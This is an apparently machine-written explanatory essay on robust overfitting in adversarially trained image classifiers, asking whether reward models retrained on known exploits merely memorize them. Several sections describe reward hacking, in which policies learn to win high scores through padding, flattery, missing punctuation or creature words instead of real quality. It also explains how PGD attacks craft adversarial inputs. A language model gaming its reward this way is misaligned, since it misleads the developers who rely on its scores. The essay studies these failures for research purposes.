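# Robust overfitting in adversarial training, and whether retrained reward models memorize known exploits

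## Adversarial training and reward models: the background

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model harder to fool. Developers alter the model's inputs, within set limits, to make it fail, then train it to answer those altered inputs correctly. The method developed in image classification, where it has a known flaw called robust overfitting: if training continues long enough, the classifier keeps getting more robust on its training images but becomes less robust on new ones. Developers of language models now use a similar procedure on reward models, which score a language model's responses during its training. They collect responses that earned a high score without deserving it, add them to the reward model's training data and retrain it. It is less clear whether retrained reward models have the same flaw, and stating that question precisely requires concepts from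 both fields.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled correctly, and searched for a very small change to the pixels that would alter the label. The resulting pictures looked unchanged to a person, but the network labelled them "ostrich". In their experiments, a good share of the altered images also fooled networks with a different design or networks trained on different data.

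Part of the explanation is the large number of values in an image, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. A small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. A simple model might multiply each value by a weight and add up the results. Shifting every value by 3% of its range, each in the direction that pushes the total the wrong way, would then change the total about as much as switching 92 average inputs from zero to full brightness. Random noise of the same size does very little, because its effects mostly cancel.

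In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) have since proved that convolutional networks (a standard design for images) with random weights almost always have adversarial examples close to a given input, and that a single gradient step finds them. The proof concerns untrained networks, so it does not account for every failure of trained ones, but it suggests that robustness has to come from training.

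### The min-max problem

To train against such inputs, developers first have to define a threat model, which is the set of alterations they will allow. The usual choice for images is the l-infinity ball, which allows any change as long as no single value moves by more than a fixed radius. For small images the standard radius is 8/255. A digital image normally stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this radius allows a change of up to 8 levels in either direction. For example, a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. All 3,072 values can change at once.

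Adversarial training then becomes a min-max problem, which Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, state in essentially this form:

$$\min_{w} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{d \in T} \; L\big(w;\; x_i + d,\; y_i\big)$$

Here x_i is one of the n training images, y_i its correct label, d an alteration from the threat model T, and w the network's weights. The loss L is a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The inner maximum selects the most damaging alteration of each image. The outer minimum is taken over the weights, to make the sum of these worst-case losses small. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this formulation central to the field. The paper stressed that the formulation is appealing because no permitted alteration can fool the network where the worst-case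 loss is small enough. But the sum includes only training images, and the guarantee doesn't extend to alterations outside the threat model.

Computing the inner maximum exactly is infeasible for a large network, so practitioners approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that raises the loss in small steps. For example, an attack with a radius of 8 and a step size of 2 might so far have changed three pixels, originally 120, 40 and 200, by +7, −3 and +1. It then computes the gradient of the loss for each pixel and keeps only the sign, which shows whether brightening that pixel would raise or lower the loss. If the signs are plus, minus and minus, the changes become +9, −5 and −1. The first is now outside the radius, so the attack cuts it back to +8, which is the projection. The next step starts from the resulting pixel values of 128, 35 and 199. Rice and colleagues use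 ten such steps in their main tests, from a random starting point.

During training, developers repeatedly run the attack on the network's current weights and then update the weights using the altered images. The adversarial examples therefore change as the network changes.

A failed attack does not prove that every attack would fail, so a model's robust error (the share of inputs it gets wrong under attack) is only a lower bound when measured with a particular attack. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, which is decent evidence that PGD gets close to the worst case.

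Results on that measure have improved, but slowly. Mądry and colleagues' model classified 46% of images correctly under their strongest attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 defended models on the same collection at radius 8/255, under a standard set of attacks tougher than theirs. The most robust model got 75.28% right, and the average was 53.44%. The top model's robustness came with lower accuracy on unaltered images, 93.6% compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier.

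### Reward models and the policy

Unlike an image of a cat, a summary or a piece of advice has no correct label, so developers who want a language model to write good ones usually start from comparisons. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, set out a version of the method that later work still follows. They paid labelers to choose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post, and released more than 64,000 of these comparisons. They used the comparisons to train a reward model, which is a language model with an extra output that returns a single number, R(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y.

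The training loss for one comparison is

$$-\log \sigma\big(R(x, y_{\text{preferred}}) - R(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. This is the Bradley-Terry loss, after a statistical model in which the difference between two scores fixes the chance that a person prefers one response to the other. Suppose the preferred summary scores 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1, σ(1) is about 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. With the scores swapped it would be 1.31. Widening the gap to 3 brings the loss down to 0.05, though never to zero, so there is always a little to gain from pushing apart a pair that the model already ranks correctly.

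The labels are noisy. In Stiennon and colleagues' project, the researchers agreed with one another on only about 73% of a sample of comparisons. A reward model that fits every label in such data also fits some of the noise.

The reward model then serves as the training signal for the policy, the language model that developers actually want to improve. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. The objective to maximize is

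$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x, y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the policy π. The second is a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as, and β sets the weight of the penalty. For a single response, the penalty is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one. If a response has become 20 times as likely, the logarithm is about 3, so with β at 0.1 the response loses about 0.3 points of reward. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps responses similar to those the reward model was trained on.

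People preferred summaries from their smaller policy to the human-written reference 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that was trained only to imitate human examples.

### Reward hacking and overoptimization

As the policy changes, it produces responses unlike any in the comparisons used to train the reward model, and the reward model gives some of them scores that no careful reader would endorse. An exploit is a kind of poor response that the reward model scores highly. Reward hacking occurs when a policy learns to produce exploits because they get high scores. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) found that some leading reward models gave high scores to responses with no punctuation and to responses with random text in the middle. Padding and flattery are more common, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large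 Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists them among the typical exploits.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a reward signal that went wrong. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward signal meant to encourage a playful, "nerdy" style. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the signal tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without those words. The habit also spread to responses outside the nerdy setting. OpenAI removed the signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. Its search also turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI does not call this reward hacking, and the habit did little harm, but the mechanism is the same, because the signal rewarded a surface feature that accompanied the quality it was supposed to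 measure.

Overoptimization is the same problem seen over the course of training. Past some point, further training raises the reward model's score while true quality falls. In a toy example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a model can answer a prompt in three ways, with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. The answers have true quality 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, for an average of 0.743. The reward model correctly scores the first answer above the second, but it scores the third highest of all because of a feature unrelated to quality. Light training mostly shifts probability from the second answer to the first, since the third is so rare, and average quality rises. Heavy training moves nearly all the probability to the third, and average quality falls towards 0.4. This reward model would have looked quite good if checked on typical answers before training.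 Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect with a gold reward model, a larger reward model that stands in for human judgment.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how far a policy can usefully move from its starting point, measured in KL divergence, given the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. In the paper's analysis, this distance grows only with the logarithm of that number, so ten times as many comparisons add about 2.3 units. But the theorem assumes that developers choose which responses to compare without any information about their true quality. Retraining on exploits deliberately drops that assumption, because developers choose the new comparisons where they know the reward model is wrong.

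### The retraining loop

Developers who retrain a reward model in rounds go through four steps, which Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, set down as an algorithm:

1. Sample pairs of responses from the current policy.
2. Have people, or a model that stands in for them, mark the better response in each pair.
3. Retrain the reward model on the new comparisons, alone or together with those from earlier rounds.
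4. Train the policy against the retrained reward model, and go back to the first step.

If the policy has found an exploit, the exploit appears among the samples and receives poor labels, so the next reward model is trained to score it lower. Bukharin and colleagues search for exploits more actively by training a separate policy solely to find them. They then add around 1,000 pairs to the data, with an ordinary response preferred and the exploit rejected. Wolf and colleagues noted that it was uncertain whether such rounds of retraining cure overoptimization, postpone it, or start a cycle in which it returns in new forms.

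### Training data and new data

Any answer depends on which data one uses to measure the model. Developers normally divide their data into three parts. They adjust the model's weights on the training set, use the validation set for choices such as when to stop training, and leave the test set alone until the end so that it gives a fair estimate of how the model does on new data. A model overfits when it keeps improving on the training set while getting worse on new data.

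Ordinary deep networks mostly avoid overfitting, although older statistical intuition would predict it for a network large enough to get every training example right. For example, one small network that Szegedy and colleagues trained on handwritten digits misclassified none of its training examples and only 1.64% of its test examples. Rice and colleagues describe it as common practice to train for as long as possible, because test performance typically keeps improving even after the network fits its training data completely.

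That reassurance applies only to unaltered inputs. Changing the training images by an average of 0.058 per pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, cut the same digit network's accuracy on them from 100% to zero. While training on adversarial examples, Goodfellow and colleagues also noticed that the error on clean validation images had levelled off but the error on attacked ones was still changing, and they used the latter to decide when to stop training.

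New data is harder to define for a reward model. It could mean a familiar exploit on a fresh prompt, or a kind of exploit that nobody has yet found. When developers retrain a reward model on known exploits, does it learn to score those exploits lower and little else, or does it become harder to exploit in general? If it does become more robust, does the gain last as retraining continues, or does it peak and fade as it does in image classifiers?

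## Learning curves: robustness on unseen images peaks and then falls

Rice and colleagues found the peak by measuring robust error throughout training instead of only at the end. Their main run repeated Mądry and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-10. They trained a Wide ResNet, a common design for image classifiers, for 200 epochs (passes through the training images). They used the same attack, ten-step PGD at radius 8/255, to train the model and to measure robust error on the test images.

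The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, started at 0.1, and training looked normal for the first 100 epochs. At epoch 100 the rate dropped to 0.01. Robust test error fell at once and soon reached 43.2%, its lowest point in the run. It then rose, while robust error on the training images kept falling. A second rate cut at epoch 150 did not reverse the rise, and robust test error averaged 51.4% over the last five epochs. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so under attack the final network misclassified about 820 more of them than the network from about 100 epochs earlier.

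Error on unaltered test images, however, fell from 13.9% at the best checkpoint to 13.4% at the end, so a developer who watched only clean accuracy would have kept training. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) examined the test images that a classifier got right under attack at its best checkpoint but wrong under attack at its last. The last checkpoint still classified most of them correctly when they were unaltered, so it had mainly become less tolerant of interference with the images.

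The 43.2% figure is slightly optimistic because Rice and colleagues picked the best checkpoint by its test results. To see how much this mattered, they trained a smaller network, a ResNet-18, and chose its checkpoint using 1,000 images held back from the training set. That checkpoint had a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the one that did best on the test set. Picking the checkpoint by test results therefore explains very little of an 8-point gap.

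### Other datasets

Rice and colleagues found the same pattern on every dataset they tried: SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet (over a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes). They also used a second threat model, the l2 ball, which limits the overall Euclidean length of the alteration instead of the change to each value.

| Dataset | Threat model | Robust test error, best | Robust test error, final | Clean test error, best checkpoint | Clean test error, final |
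|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | l-infinity, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| SVHN | l2, 128/255 | 25.2% | 26.4% | 7.2% | 7.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% | 11.3% | 11.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 47.3% | 45.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | l2, 128/255 | 56.8% | 62.5% | 37.5% | 39.9% |
| ImageNet | l-infinity, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 37.0% | 50.5% |

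The ImageNet result is the most dramatic and the hardest to interpret. Rice and colleagues continued training a published robust model instead of starting from scratch. Its robust error first fell from 66.4% to 62.7%, then rose sharply. The final robust error varied by almost 9 points from epoch to epoch, and clean error rose by 13.5 points, so the network also got worse at ordinary classification. In a second ImageNet run, under an l2 limit, robust error rose from 63.0% to 94.8%, though the paper gives three different values for the radius. The CIFAR and SVHN runs are better evidence for a loss specific to robustness.

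The amount of robust overfitting also depends on how much the attacker may change each image. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers at perturbation radii of 2, 4, 6 and 8/255. The overfitting was severe at the larger radii and much less pronounced at 2/255.

### Learning-rate schedules

The turning point on CIFAR-10 came right after a sudden cut in the learning rate, so Rice and colleagues tried four gentler schedules on the ResNet-18 to see whether the cut might have caused it. One lowered the rate by 0.01 every 50 epochs over a run of 500. Another interpolated linearly between the two rates, a third followed a cosine curve, and the last raised the rate to a maximum and brought it back down to zero. The curves became smoother, but robust overfitting remained, and none of the four reached an error as low as the abrupt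 schedule's best.

The abrupt cut in the learning rate thus produces both the best checkpoint and the decline that follows it. Small adjustments to the cut made little difference. Cutting the rate to 0.006 instead of 0.01 lowered the best robust error from 46.7% to 46.0%, but the network still overfitted afterwards.

On SVHN, where training started at the lower learning rate of 0.01, robust error began to rise before any cut to the rate. With the l2 limit, it rose from the ninth epoch. One ImageNet model's robust error barely changed until its learning rate fell to 0.001. Rice and colleagues suggest that robust overfitting begins once the learning rate is below some threshold, which a sudden cut crosses in one step.

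A short enough training schedule can hide robust overfitting. Training with a less compute-intensive, single-step attack for only 50 epochs gave a final robust error of 53.2%, about the same as the best checkpoint of a 200-epoch run. Training for more epochs brought the overfitting back.

### Network size and double descent

Larger networks were more robust but still overfit. Doubling the width of the Wide ResNet lowered its best robust test error from 43.2% to 41.8% and its final error from 51.4% to 48.8%, leaving a gap of 7 points between best and final. At every width Rice and colleagues tried, the best checkpoint fit the attacked training images less well than the final one.

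This decline is hard to reconcile with double descent, the usual account of why deep networks don't overfit. In double descent, test error falls as a model grows, then rises, then falls again once the model is large enough. Rice and colleagues found this pattern in robust error when they varied the width of their networks. The second fall began at a width factor of 5, well before the networks could fit every attacked training image. Longer training made robust test error worse at each width, even though, like greater width, it lets a network fit its data more closely. They concluded that robust overfitting and double descent were separate phenomena.

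Training for 200 epochs may not have been long enough to support that conclusion. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, kept the learning rate fixed and trained for far longer. In a fairly large network, robust test error fell, rose, and began to fall again after about 1,000 epochs. In a medium-sized network it fell and then rose, and in a small one it fell throughout. Dong et al. therefore regard robust overfitting as the early part of a double descent over training time, and attribute it to errors in the labels of attacked images, one of several proposed causes. Even if they are right, few developers would train five times as long in the hope of a second descent, and on ordinary schedules robustness on unseen images still peaks and then falls.

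### What the curves meant for earlier progress

TRADES, a training method published in 2019, adjusts the balance between clean and robust accuracy. Its reported robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10 looked like a large improvement on plain PGD training. When Rice and colleagues ran the public TRADES code to the end of the longer schedule, robust test error again rose, from 44.1% at the best checkpoint to 50.6% at the end.

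They then used the best checkpoint from plain PGD training too. With the same network design and TRADES's own 20-step attack, PGD had a robust error of 42.3%, slightly lower than TRADES's. PGD also had the lower error under their own somewhat stronger attack, at 43.2% compared with 45.0% for TRADES.

The TRADES code cut the learning rate at epoch 75 and stopped training at epoch 76, one epoch into the brief period when a network is most robust. Plain PGD training was not scheduled to stop in that period, so comparisons between the two credited the TRADES algorithm with a gain that came largely from when training stopped. Rice and colleagues concluded more broadly that early stopping could match virtually all the recent improvements on PGD training. Their direct evidence concerns TRADES, but it makes any comparison between final checkpoints suspect.

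### Unseen images, not unseen attacks

Rice and colleagues measured robustness on held-out images, using the same threat model and method of attack as in training. The particular alterations of the test images are new, but they come from the same permitted set as those in training. The learning curves therefore don't measure whether a classifier has memorized the attacks it trained on and fails against others.

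Robustness to new kinds of attack needs a separate test. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) includes one on CIFAR-10, using attacks under limits the classifiers weren't trained on. One is the l1 limit, which caps the total change to the image but lets an attacker alter a few values drastically. A ResNet-18 trained only under the l-infinity limit got 45.8% of images right under l-infinity attacks at its best checkpoint, but just 8.1% under l1 attacks. This weakness was already present at the peak, before overfitting could have caused it. Training on both kinds of attack raised the l1 figure to 52.2%.

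The two kinds of robustness can also move separately as training continues. When the same network was trained under the l-infinity limit with Muon, a newer method of updating weights, its accuracy under l-infinity attacks hardly changed between the best checkpoint and the last (43.9% and 43.7%), but its accuracy under l1 attacks fell from 10.2% to 6.0%. In a vision transformer trained under the same limit with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard update method, l-infinity accuracy fell by almost 5 points while accuracy under unfamiliar l2 attacks rose by 2. Choosing the best checkpoints by l-infinity robustness, as the study did, somewhat exaggerates the l-infinity declines, but the two kinds of robustness still need separate curves.

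*Learning What Not to Learn* (2026) reports "robust generalization overfitting" in a model that links images with text. The term resembles "robust overfitting" but refers to a gap in robust loss between classes included in adversarial training and classes left out of it. The gap appeared at every training length from 50 to 200 epochs.

The closest equivalent in a reward model would be that it catches fewer familiar exploits on new prompts as retraining continues. The curves from Rice and colleagues don't show whether a reward model would fail on new kinds of exploit.

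### Catastrophic overfitting

Some classifiers do overfit to the attack itself. This can happen when developers save computation by replacing PGD's many small steps with one large step, the fast gradient sign method. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) showed that this shortcut can work well, training a CIFAR-10 classifier to 45% accuracy under PGD attacks in six minutes. They also described what they named catastrophic overfitting, in which slightly different settings made accuracy under PGD fall to zero within a couple of epochs, even on the training images.

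In one comparison, a network trained on attacks that started from the unaltered image got 0% right under a 50-step PGD attack, while a network trained on attacks that started from a random point within the threat model got 44% right. Wong and colleagues attribute the failure to the fact that a full-sized step from the unaltered image moves each value by exactly the radius, up or down, or not at all. They think the network learns to resist only those changes and nothing in between. When they ran PGD on a collapsed network, the successful alterations did tend to lie in between.

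The collapse is fast. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026), accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch, and checkpoints saved every 25 batches showed that the drop took about 75 batches. The network still resisted the single-step attack and its clean accuracy rose, so the ordinary training log did not reveal the failure. In *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization* (Lin, Yu and Liu, 2023), robustness at twice the usual radius fell from its peak to almost zero in 18 weight updates. Over those updates, a growing number of the training attacks lowered the network's loss instead of raising it. Training on these failed attacks distorted the network further, which produced more of them.

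*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes catastrophic overfitting as overfitting to the weaker attack, not to the training data. Running a stronger attack on the training images can therefore distinguish it from ordinary robust overfitting. A network with catastrophic overfitting fails, whereas one with ordinary robust overfitting does well because its weakness appears only on new images. The two can also occur independently. Rice and colleagues prevented catastrophic overfitting by shortening the single step to 7/255, but robust test error still rose from 53.7% to 59.8% by the end of training.

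### Newer classifiers and language models

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reproduced the basic curve in a ResNet-18. Robust test accuracy jumped after the learning-rate cut at epoch 100 and then declined. A training method that formulates the attack differently avoided the decline.

Robust overfitting also appears in vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* trained two sizes on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs under the l-infinity limit. With SGD, robust error rose from 69.0% at the best checkpoint to 73.9% at the last in the smaller model, and from 65.7% to 74.4% in the larger one, which has about 300 million parameters. With Muon, the smaller model's error rose more, from 69.6% to 80.1%. With sharpness-aware minimization, which favours weights whose loss changes little when they are changed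 slightly, the smaller model's error was 71.9% at the best checkpoint and 71.5% at the last. Both figures are higher than SGD's error at its best checkpoint but lower than its error at the last.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) proved in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* that a simplified transformer can fit its attacked training data almost perfectly and still be robust on new data. The proof requires a strong enough signal relative to the noise in the data, and a moderate attack radius. Robust overfitting is common in practice, but fitting attacked data closely does not always cause it.

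The evidence for language models is thin. The nearest match is an experiment in *It's Morphin' Time!* (2020), which attacked models by changing the inflections of words. Before adversarial training, the attack cut a translation model's score by 56%. After one epoch on adversarial examples, it cut the score by only 20%. Three more epochs recovered some of the performance lost on ordinary text but made the model less robust to new adversarial examples. This fits the pattern of a peak followed by a fall, but it is one model measured at two points. A question-answering model in the same paper stayed robust when the attack was run again after one epoch, and the paper reports no comparable decline after four. In *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020), attacks on text classifiers succeeded less often as adversarial training went on.

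Most work on larger language models has not tested for robust overfitting. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) plots attack success over the first few rounds of adversarial training, including for attacks that were not used in training, but those rounds are too early to show a late decline. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) reports that adversarially trained models still fail on simple variations, and attributes part of the problem to training data that covers too little of what users might write. A model could have that weakness throughout training, so these failures alone don't show that its robustness declined. To establish robust overfitting, researchers would need to follow one model through a long training run and attack it repeatedly on both training prompts and new ones.

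## Experiments with remedies: early stopping, weight averaging and more data

The simplest remedy for robust overfitting is early stopping, which means going back to a checkpoint from before the decline. Since 2020, researchers have judged other remedies largely by whether they beat early stopping. Averaging a network's weights during training usually beats it by a point or two, as does adversarial weight perturbation, which trains a network to tolerate small changes to its own weights. Extra training images help most, and half a million have been enough to eliminate the decline in ordinary training runs.

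### Early stopping

Early stopping relies on a validation set. While training their ResNet-18, Rice and colleagues repeatedly ran new PGD attacks on the 1,000 held-back images, recorded the robust error, and kept the checkpoint where it was lowest. Developers can still train to the end and then go back to that checkpoint.

Choosing the checkpoint on a 1,000-image validation set instead of the test set raised robust test error by only 0.2 points, or about 20 images in 10,000. A validation set of this size is large enough to make a decline of several points easy to see. Chance can easily shift its error rate by 1.6 points, but every checkpoint is tested on the same images, so much of that chance error cancels in comparisons.

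Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, used a stricter version of early stopping. For each setting, they trained two networks, chose a checkpoint from each with a 40-step PGD attack on 1,024 validation images, and kept the network that did better on those images. They ran a much tougher set of attacks on the test images only after making that choice. They and most later researchers report robust accuracy, the share of attacked images that a network classifies correctly. One large network trained with MART had a robust accuracy of 71.1% under 20-step PGD but only 60.6% under the tougher attacks, so relying on the weaker attack would have overstated its robust accuracy by 10.5 points.

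Their results also qualify the conclusion that early stopping could match virtually all the improvements on PGD training. When they applied early stopping to both methods, TRADES had a robust accuracy of 51.9%, while plain PGD training averaged 50.8% over ten runs that varied by only about 0.2 points. With extra training images, TRADES was again about a point ahead. Early stopping therefore explains much of the gain once credited to TRADES, but probably not all of it.

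Early stopping also gives up whatever the network would have learned later. In Wu, Xia and Wang's *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020), the early-stopped network resisted attacks on only about 60% of its training images, 20 points fewer than at the end of the run. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) also notes that the most robust checkpoint is often not the most accurate one on unaltered images. A better remedy would let training continue without the loss of robustness.

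### Standard remedies for overfitting

Rice and colleagues tried several methods that reduce overfitting in ordinary training. An l1 penalty adds the absolute size of the weights to the loss, and an l2 penalty adds their squares, so both push the network towards smaller weights. Cutout blanks out a random square of each training image. Mixup blends two images and their labels, so that a picture might count as 70% cat and 30% truck. They also tried a semi-supervised method, which added 500,000 unlabeled photographs and used an ordinary classifier to guess their labels.

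The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with the best setting found for each method. The final figures are averages over the last five epochs, except in the first row, where the final figure comes from the checkpoint chosen using validation images.

| Method | Robust test error, final | Robust test error, best checkpoint | Clean test error, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on validation images | 46.9% | 46.7% | 18.2% |
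| l1 penalty | 53.0% | 48.6% | 15.4% |
| l2 penalty | 55.2% | 46.4% | 14.9% |
| Cutout | 48.8% | 46.7% | 16.4% |
| Mixup | 49.1% | 46.3% | 19.0% |
| Semi-supervised data | 47.1% | 40.2% | 17.2% |

(The paper also gives 51.4% as the final error for the l2 penalty, but the gap of 8.8 points that it reports fits 55.2%.)

When training ran to the end, none of the methods beat early stopping. Only the extra photographs helped much when combined with it. The best checkpoints with mixup and the l2 penalty were 0.3 or 0.4 points ahead of early stopping alone, which is within the sampling error of a 10,000-image test. Stronger penalties prevented overfitting only by making the network worse. Its training and test errors became equal because it no longer fit the training images well.

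The semi-supervised run differed in that its robust error showed no clear upward trend, but the error swung over a range of almost 10 points from epoch to epoch, even after the training error had settled. Sampling error on the test set is only about half a point, so the swings reflect real changes in the network. A developer would still want a validation set here, to avoid choosing an epoch with high robust error rather than to avoid training too long.

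### Weight averaging

Weight averaging combines the weights from many points in a training run into one network. The plain mean of k checkpoints is

$$\bar{w} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j$$

The other common version is an exponential moving average, which the training program updates after every step:

$$\bar{w} \leftarrow \tau \, \bar{w} + (1 - \tau)\, w$$

Here w is the current set of weights, and τ is the decay rate, a number slightly below 1. Training continues from w, and the average is used only afterwards.

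Suppose a network has two weights, and three successive checkpoints are (1.0, 0.2), (1.2, 0.4) and (5.0, 0.3). Their mean is (2.4, 0.3). An exponential moving average that starts at the first checkpoint, with τ at 0.5, moves to (1.1, 0.3) and then to (3.05, 0.3), because the latest checkpoint counts for half. In practice τ is much closer to 1, and at 0.999 the average mainly covers the last thousand or so updates.

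Weight averaging takes very little extra compute. Developers have long combined several networks to get better predictions, but adversarially training even one network takes a lot of compute. In *Adversarial Training with Stochastic Weight Average*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proposed averaging the weights from a single run instead. A month later, Gowal and colleagues found that an exponential moving average of the weights added 1.4 points of robust accuracy to plain PGD training on CIFAR-10, slightly more than switching to TRADES did. With extra training images, it added 0.7 points. The averaged network also stayed near its peak for about 25 epochs, so the exact choice of checkpoint mattered less.

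Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, combined weight averaging with distillation, in which a network learns to reproduce the probabilities that another network, the teacher, assigns to each class. A teacher might rate a picture 80% cat and 15% dog, a less extreme target than a label of 100% cat. According to AI-SCHOLAR's *A Smoothing Method For Robust Overfitting Suppression*, their loss adds two terms to the usual adversarial loss, one for matching an adversarially trained teacher and one for matching an ordinary teacher. In tests on five datasets, under two threat models and with three training methods, the combination raised robust accuracy by 0.2 to 2.0 points and clean accuracy by 3.7 to 6.7 points.

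Those gains came from the combination, so it is hard to tell how much averaging contributed. Dong and colleagues later reported that distillation alone can reduce robust overfitting if tuned properly. They also warned that the benefit of averaging may depend heavily on the decay rate and the epoch when averaging starts.

### When averaging fails

Weight averaging can't help much if most of the checkpoints in the average have already overfitted. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, tracked an averaged network through a full training run on CIFAR-10. It was more robust than the unaveraged network, but its robustness also declined after the learning rate cut. An exponential moving average gives old weights less and less influence, so late in training it consists almost entirely of overfitted ones.

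They then varied the decay rate. With ordinary training images, randomly cropped and flipped, robustness was highest at a decay rate of 0.9925. At their batch size, that average covers little more than one epoch. Longer averages did worse because they included too many degraded checkpoints.

Training with CutMix, which replaces a rectangle in one image with a piece of another, changed the result. The unaveraged network's robustness now stayed flat after the learning-rate cut, and longer averages were always better. The averaged network improved throughout training and ended with a robust accuracy of 57.5%, compared with 54.4% for random cropping with averaging. On a network with about seven times as many parameters, the figures were 60.1% and 57.2%.

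Earlier studies, including those of Rice and colleagues and Gowal and colleagues, had found that such augmentation didn't improve robustness, and it still didn't at the best checkpoint of a network without weight averaging. But CutMix produced a long series of checkpoints that were about equally robust and made different mistakes. Rebuffi and colleagues compared three checkpoints from one run on 10,000 test images and found that each got an average of 888 images wrong that the other two got right.

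They argue that averaging the weights then works much like averaging the predictions of several networks. Averaging the predictions of two separately trained CutMix networks raised robust accuracy to 56.4%, 3.8 points higher than a single network. A single run with averaged weights reached even higher robust accuracy.

The benefits of CutMix were uneven. On SVHN it added only half a point. Rebuffi and colleagues had expected this, because the house-number photographs often contain several digits and a pasted rectangle can mix them up. On a ResNet-18 it raised robust accuracy by 1.8 points but lowered clean accuracy by 2.6. Cutout, a similar method, also improved the averaged network but did not stop the overfitting.

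Rebuffi and colleagues conclude that averaging helps most when there is little robust overfitting to begin with. Their comparison of CutMix and random cropping supports this, but two other results fit less well. With no augmentation, not even cropping, averaging raised robust accuracy from 42.3% to 49.7%, a larger gain than with CutMix, although overfitting should have been at its worst there. And in Gowal and colleagues' experiments, averaging added less when extra images were available, when it should have added more. I think the safer, narrower conclusion is that a long average is useful only if the checkpoints in it are still good.

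### Taking the median instead

Hu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *MEAT*, tried to make averaging less sensitive to bad checkpoints by taking the median of each weight across checkpoints. In the example above, the medians are 1.2 and 0.3, so the stray value of 5.0 has no effect. Hu and colleagues suggest that overfitting produces such stray values, which a mean only dilutes. One drawback is that an exact median requires the values from all earlier checkpoints, whereas a program can update a mean as it goes.

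They trained a Wide ResNet for 120 epochs and took medians over checkpoints from epoch 60 onwards. The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack, the standard set of four strong attacks. SEAT is an earlier method that uses an exponential moving average.

| Method | CIFAR-10, best | CIFAR-10, last | CIFAR-100, best | CIFAR-100, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 45.6% | 42.0% | 22.5% | 17.0% |
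| Weight averaging | 52.8% | 49.9% | 28.8% | 25.2% |
| SEAT | 54.8% | 48.0% | 29.7% | 22.1% |
| Median | 55.2% | 54.3% | 30.6% | 27.4% |

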